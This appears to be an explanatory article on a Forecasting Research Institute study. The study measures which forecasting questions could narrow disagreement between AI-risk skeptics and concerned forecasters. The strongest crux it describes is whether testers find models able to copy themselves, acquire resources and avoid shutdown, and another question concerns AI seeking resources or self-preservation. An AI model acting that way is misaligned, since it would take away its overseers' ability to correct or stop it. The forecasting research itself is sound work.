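$D(q,p)$ is the average improvement in logarithmic score from replacing the old probability $p$ with the new one $q$, if $q$ is right. In the example, the value of information is about 0.013. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% would gain about 0.244 from finding out for certain whether it will happen, which is the maximum possible, so the crux provides about 5% of that.

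Half the concerned participants had a question worth at least 5.3% of their maximum, and half the skeptics had one worth at least 9.5%. These figures are probably slightly too high, because FRI picked each person's best question from the whole set after seeing the answers, and some questions will have ranked first because of careless guesses.

A low estimate also limits how much its holder can expect to raise it. A skeptic at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. A concerned participant at 20% could consistently give a chance of nearly 80% to coming down to the skeptic's estimate. If evidence brings the two sides together, both should therefore expect most of the movement to come from the concerned side.

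### When an answer brings two people together

A question can teach both sides a great deal and still leave them as far apart as before. FRI's second measure, the "value of discrimination", is the disagreement between two people now minus the disagreement they can expect once the question resolves. If their estimates of the risk are $a$ and $b$, their disagreement is

$$G(a,b)=D(a,b)+D(b,a)$$

and the value of discrimination is

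$$\text{VOD}=G(a,b)-\left[c\,G(a_1,b_1)+(1-c)\,G(a_0,b_0)\right]$$

with the same subscripts as before. The two people usually disagree about the chance of the crux, so FRI sets $c$ by taking the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means they should expect to disagree less, and a negative one means they should expect to disagree more.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe a question that would almost completely settle a dispute. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and well under 1% if it doesn't. They differ only because Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Once they know whether it has happened, more than 99% of their disagreement disappears.

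The example works because Alice and Bob agree about what the growth would mean but disagree about how likely it is. If they gave it the same chance, the gap between their estimates would, on average, stay the same or grow once they learned the answer, because each person's possible new estimates would average out to the old one. A question like theirs is therefore useful only when the two sides expect different things in the near future, and the skeptics and the concerned participants often didn't.

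### The strongest crux

The best crux by this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise ways of copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down when operating "in the wild". For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, no other question was expected to reduce the disagreement more. The next best question came first for only seven pairs.

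FRI illustrates the effect with the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom it calls Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk by 2100, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if the finding happens | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Their combined estimate of the chance of the finding is about 22%. On FRI's logarithmic measure, they should expect their disagreement to shrink by 5.35%, which FRI converts into about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points. A plain weighted average of the last two gaps gives a reduction of about 1.0 point. On either calculation, about 95% of the disagreement would remain after they learned the answer to one of the best questions that 22 people found in two months.

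Blake and Yael would disagree more if METR found the three abilities. They can expect to end up closer only because METR probably won't find them, in which case Yael would become less worried and Blake's view would hardly change. The same is true of the groups as a whole. The median concerned participant gave METR a 25% chance of finding the abilities, and would lower their risk estimate from 25% to about 22.8% if it didn't. The median skeptic gave it a 1% chance, and would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if it did.

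That tenfold rise adds little to the skeptics' own value of information, because they thought it so unlikely. When FRI recalculated how much the skeptics would learn if the concerned participants were right about the chances, the median value for this question rose about 120-fold. The skeptics might therefore change their minds by 2030 far more than they expected to.

An announcement could sound alarming without meeting the definition. For example, a model that copies itself in a controlled test has shown only one of the three abilities, and has not shown it in the wild. People could still disagree about what a clear finding meant. One skeptic said that the abilities might be present "only barely" and that people would probably respond by strengthening safeguards. Some concerned participants said such a finding would reassure them because it would show that testers were catching dangerous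 abilities in time.

### How firm the conditional answers are

FRI asked this question in both the ten-minute and the one-hour format, with slightly different wording. The median concerned participant gave the finding a 40% chance in the ten-minute format and 25% in the one-hour format. The skeptics gave it a 1% chance in both. They said the finding would raise their estimate of the risk to 0.25% in the ten-minute format and to 1% in the one-hour format.

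Another question produced an even bigger change. FRI asked about two separate events by 2030 in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. The concerned participants' median estimate of existential catastrophe if this happened rose to 37% in their quick answers, but fell to 17% after an hour's thought. One person answered 90% and another 6%.

People may also be poor judges of what will change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the concerned participants often didn't expect particular policies to affect their estimates much, yet several became less worried during the project because politicians were paying more attention to AI. The rankings are also uncertain because each side had only 11 people. When FRI repeatedly drew new samples from the same participants, the order of most of the skeptics' questions looked like noise. The low expected convergence is probably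 a more reliable finding than the exact order of the questions.

### Why growth and new abilities told them little

Six questions had no value of information for the median member of either group. One was whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year on average between 2023 and 2030. More than half the participants on each side saw little connection between economic growth and AI risk. Some remembered that growth had passed 4% in the late 1990s, so growth that fast wouldn't even be clear evidence that AI had changed the economy.

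Most participants said that much faster economic growth would change how worried they were, but they disagreed about the direction. FRI asked how likely it was that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median answer was 43% among the concerned participants and 2% among the skeptics, and every concerned participant gave a higher chance than every skeptic. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make them more worried, eight said it would make them less worried, and four would not change their estimate. Some thought it would show that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, while others thought it would show that people had learned to control powerful AI.

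Most participants in the collaboration would learn something from explosive growth, but the median pair could expect their disagreement to grow by about 5%. This weakens the hope, based on the survey after the XPT, that such growth would bring the two sides together.

Many questions about new AI abilities were weak cruxes because both sides already expected the abilities or didn't think they were dangerous in themselves. On a question about AI coding, the concerned participants gave a 65% chance and the skeptics 70%. The skeptics' median estimate of the risk was the same whichever way the question resolved. The question of whether AI would write both published review articles and best-selling apps by itself was another of the six that had no value of information for the median member of either group.

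Poor wording probably spoiled some questions. Both sides thought it mattered whether AI systems with different aims would all start seeking resources and trying to preserve themselves. But when FRI asked whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples of this by 2030, one participant thought that would be easy to demonstrate, and another said the answer depended entirely on who was judging. The METR question is about the same fear but requires abilities that could do real damage.

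### Each side would listen to its own people

For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the skeptics, FRI asked whether, in 2030, the median XPT superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. If so, the median skeptic would raise their own estimate from 0.1% to 1%. For the concerned participants, it asked whether at least three of five well-known AI alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their own from 25% to 6%.

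Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the second question would not change their estimates. It was also the question most likely to widen the gap between the groups, because the concerned participants would become more worried if the researchers didn't change their minds, while the skeptics' estimates would stay the same.

Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants were mostly not planning to copy their peers. The participants probably assumed that people whose reasoning they trusted would change their minds only for good reasons, which would convince them too. That is still a form of deference, and it doesn't help an outsider who hasn't decided whom to trust. The skeptics would treat a change of mind by superforecasters as strong evidence, but only because they had already decided to trust superforecasters' reasoning.

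### Combining questions in a tree

Several cruxes together might resolve more of the disagreement than any one could, but their effects don't simply add up. An AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown is probably more likely to be able to write and release new AI systems, so evidence of one ability makes the other less surprising. FRI didn't ask participants how they would respond to combinations of events, so nobody knows how much disagreement would remain if a dozen questions resolved in the same direction.

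The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) conditional trees project is meant to deal with combinations of questions. According to FRI, it uses AI experts' forecasts to build the tree of conditional probabilities that is most informative about AI risk. The experts also suggested some of the candidate cruxes for the collaboration.

In such a tree, each question splits the future into branches, and the best next question can differ between branches. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10%. They think a dangerous finding has a 25% chance of occurring, and would raise their risk estimate to 25% if it did and lower it to 5% if it didn't. If it occurs, their next question is whether governments will fail to respond, which they give a 40% chance. They would put the risk at 40% if governments fail to respond and 15% if governments respond. The path with both the finding and the failure has a 10% chance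 and contributes four of the original ten percentage points of risk. Without the finding, governments may have nothing to respond to, so a question about new training methods might be more useful.

A tree also shows the step at which two people disagree. One may doubt that the dangerous finding will be made, while the other expects it but trusts governments to respond. But each extra step needs another conditional forecast, and such forecasts were unsteady even for single events.

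### Agreement over 1,000 years

The two sides were much closer when FRI asked about a longer period and a broader set of bad outcomes. The set included extinction caused by AI, the loss of at least half the human population, and a fall in typical well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that at least one of these would happen in the next 1,000 years, and the median skeptic gave 30%.

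| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these outcomes | 60% | 70% |

The 40% and 30% come from the last row. The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to almost 40%, which doesn't match the 70% below them. Medians of separate answers don't have to add up, but the mismatch shows how rough the figures are.

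The skeptics are the more pessimistic group about the century after 2100. If none of these outcomes has happened by then, the median forecasts imply about a 13% chance of one in the following century for the skeptics and under 5% for the concerned participants. The concerned participants seem to think the danger will be settled one way or the other this century, while the skeptics expect it to arrive later and last longer.

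Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, but the table doesn't show that the two sides agree about extinction. The skeptics' medians for the three kinds of AI-caused extinction before 2100 add up to about 0.06%, so nearly all of their 7.6% comes from less extreme disasters. The concerned participants' medians for the same three add up to 15.5%. FRI's figures for the later periods cover all the outcomes together, and the skeptics may think extinction is a small part of the risk then too.

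The groups learned little from questions about 2030, partly because someone who expects most of the danger after 2100 will hardly be surprised by a quiet 2030. Only the concerned participants typically expected AI to displace humans as the main force in the world by 2045, so questions that resolve in the 2040s should separate the groups far better. People may not need to wait until then to make some decisions. One skeptic thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25% chance.

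### What 2030 can reveal about the forecasters

If one group gives an event a much higher chance than the other does, the outcome is evidence about which group forecasts better, even if neither thinks the event has anything to do with extinction. The table compares the two groups' median chances on some of the collaboration's questions about 2030 and gives the odds by which each answer would favour one group.

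| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | Concerned, 8 to 1 | Skeptics, 4.5 to 1 |
| Four peer-reviewed examples of AI seeking resources or self-preservation | 65% | 14% | Concerned, 4.6 to 1 | Skeptics, 2.5 to 1 |
| METR or a similar body finds the three abilities | 25% | 1% | Concerned, 25 to 1 | Skeptics, 1.3 to 1 |
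| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | Skeptics, 2 to 1 | Concerned, 1.1 to 1 |

The first question is the table's best test of which group forecasts better, because either answer would be strong evidence, though it had no value of information for the median member of either group. The METR question was the strongest crux, but the answer both groups thought more likely would give almost no evidence of which had forecast better.

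The answers on testing are also surprising, because one of the skeptics' main reasons for a low estimate is their confidence that society will respond well. They may expect governments to act only after AI has done visible harm. On another question about AI regulation, which participants considered for an hour, the skeptics gave a higher probability than the other side (50% against 36%). A single question about government is therefore a poor guide to how well either side understands government.

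These odds apply to the 22 participants, and only half of them, the skeptics, came from the XPT. The question about whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists is more useful for settling the dispute between the XPT's own groups than the questions about standard AI tests, because the groups made similar forecasts for 2030 on those tests.

The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much to trust forecasters about 2100 if they turn out to be right about 2030. That depends on how much of their skill carries over from short-run to long-run forecasts. Suppose an outsider starts with equal confidence in the XPT's two groups and thinks there is a 30% chance that skill carries over fully and a 70% chance that it doesn't carry over at all. If Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists, the result favours the experts by nine to one. The outsider's confidence that the experts are the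 better short-run forecasters then rises from 50% to 90%, but the weight on their extinction estimate rises only to 62%. The weighted average of the two groups' medians rises from 1.7% to 2.0%. If he doesn't affirm it, which both groups thought far more likely, the average stays at about 1.7%.
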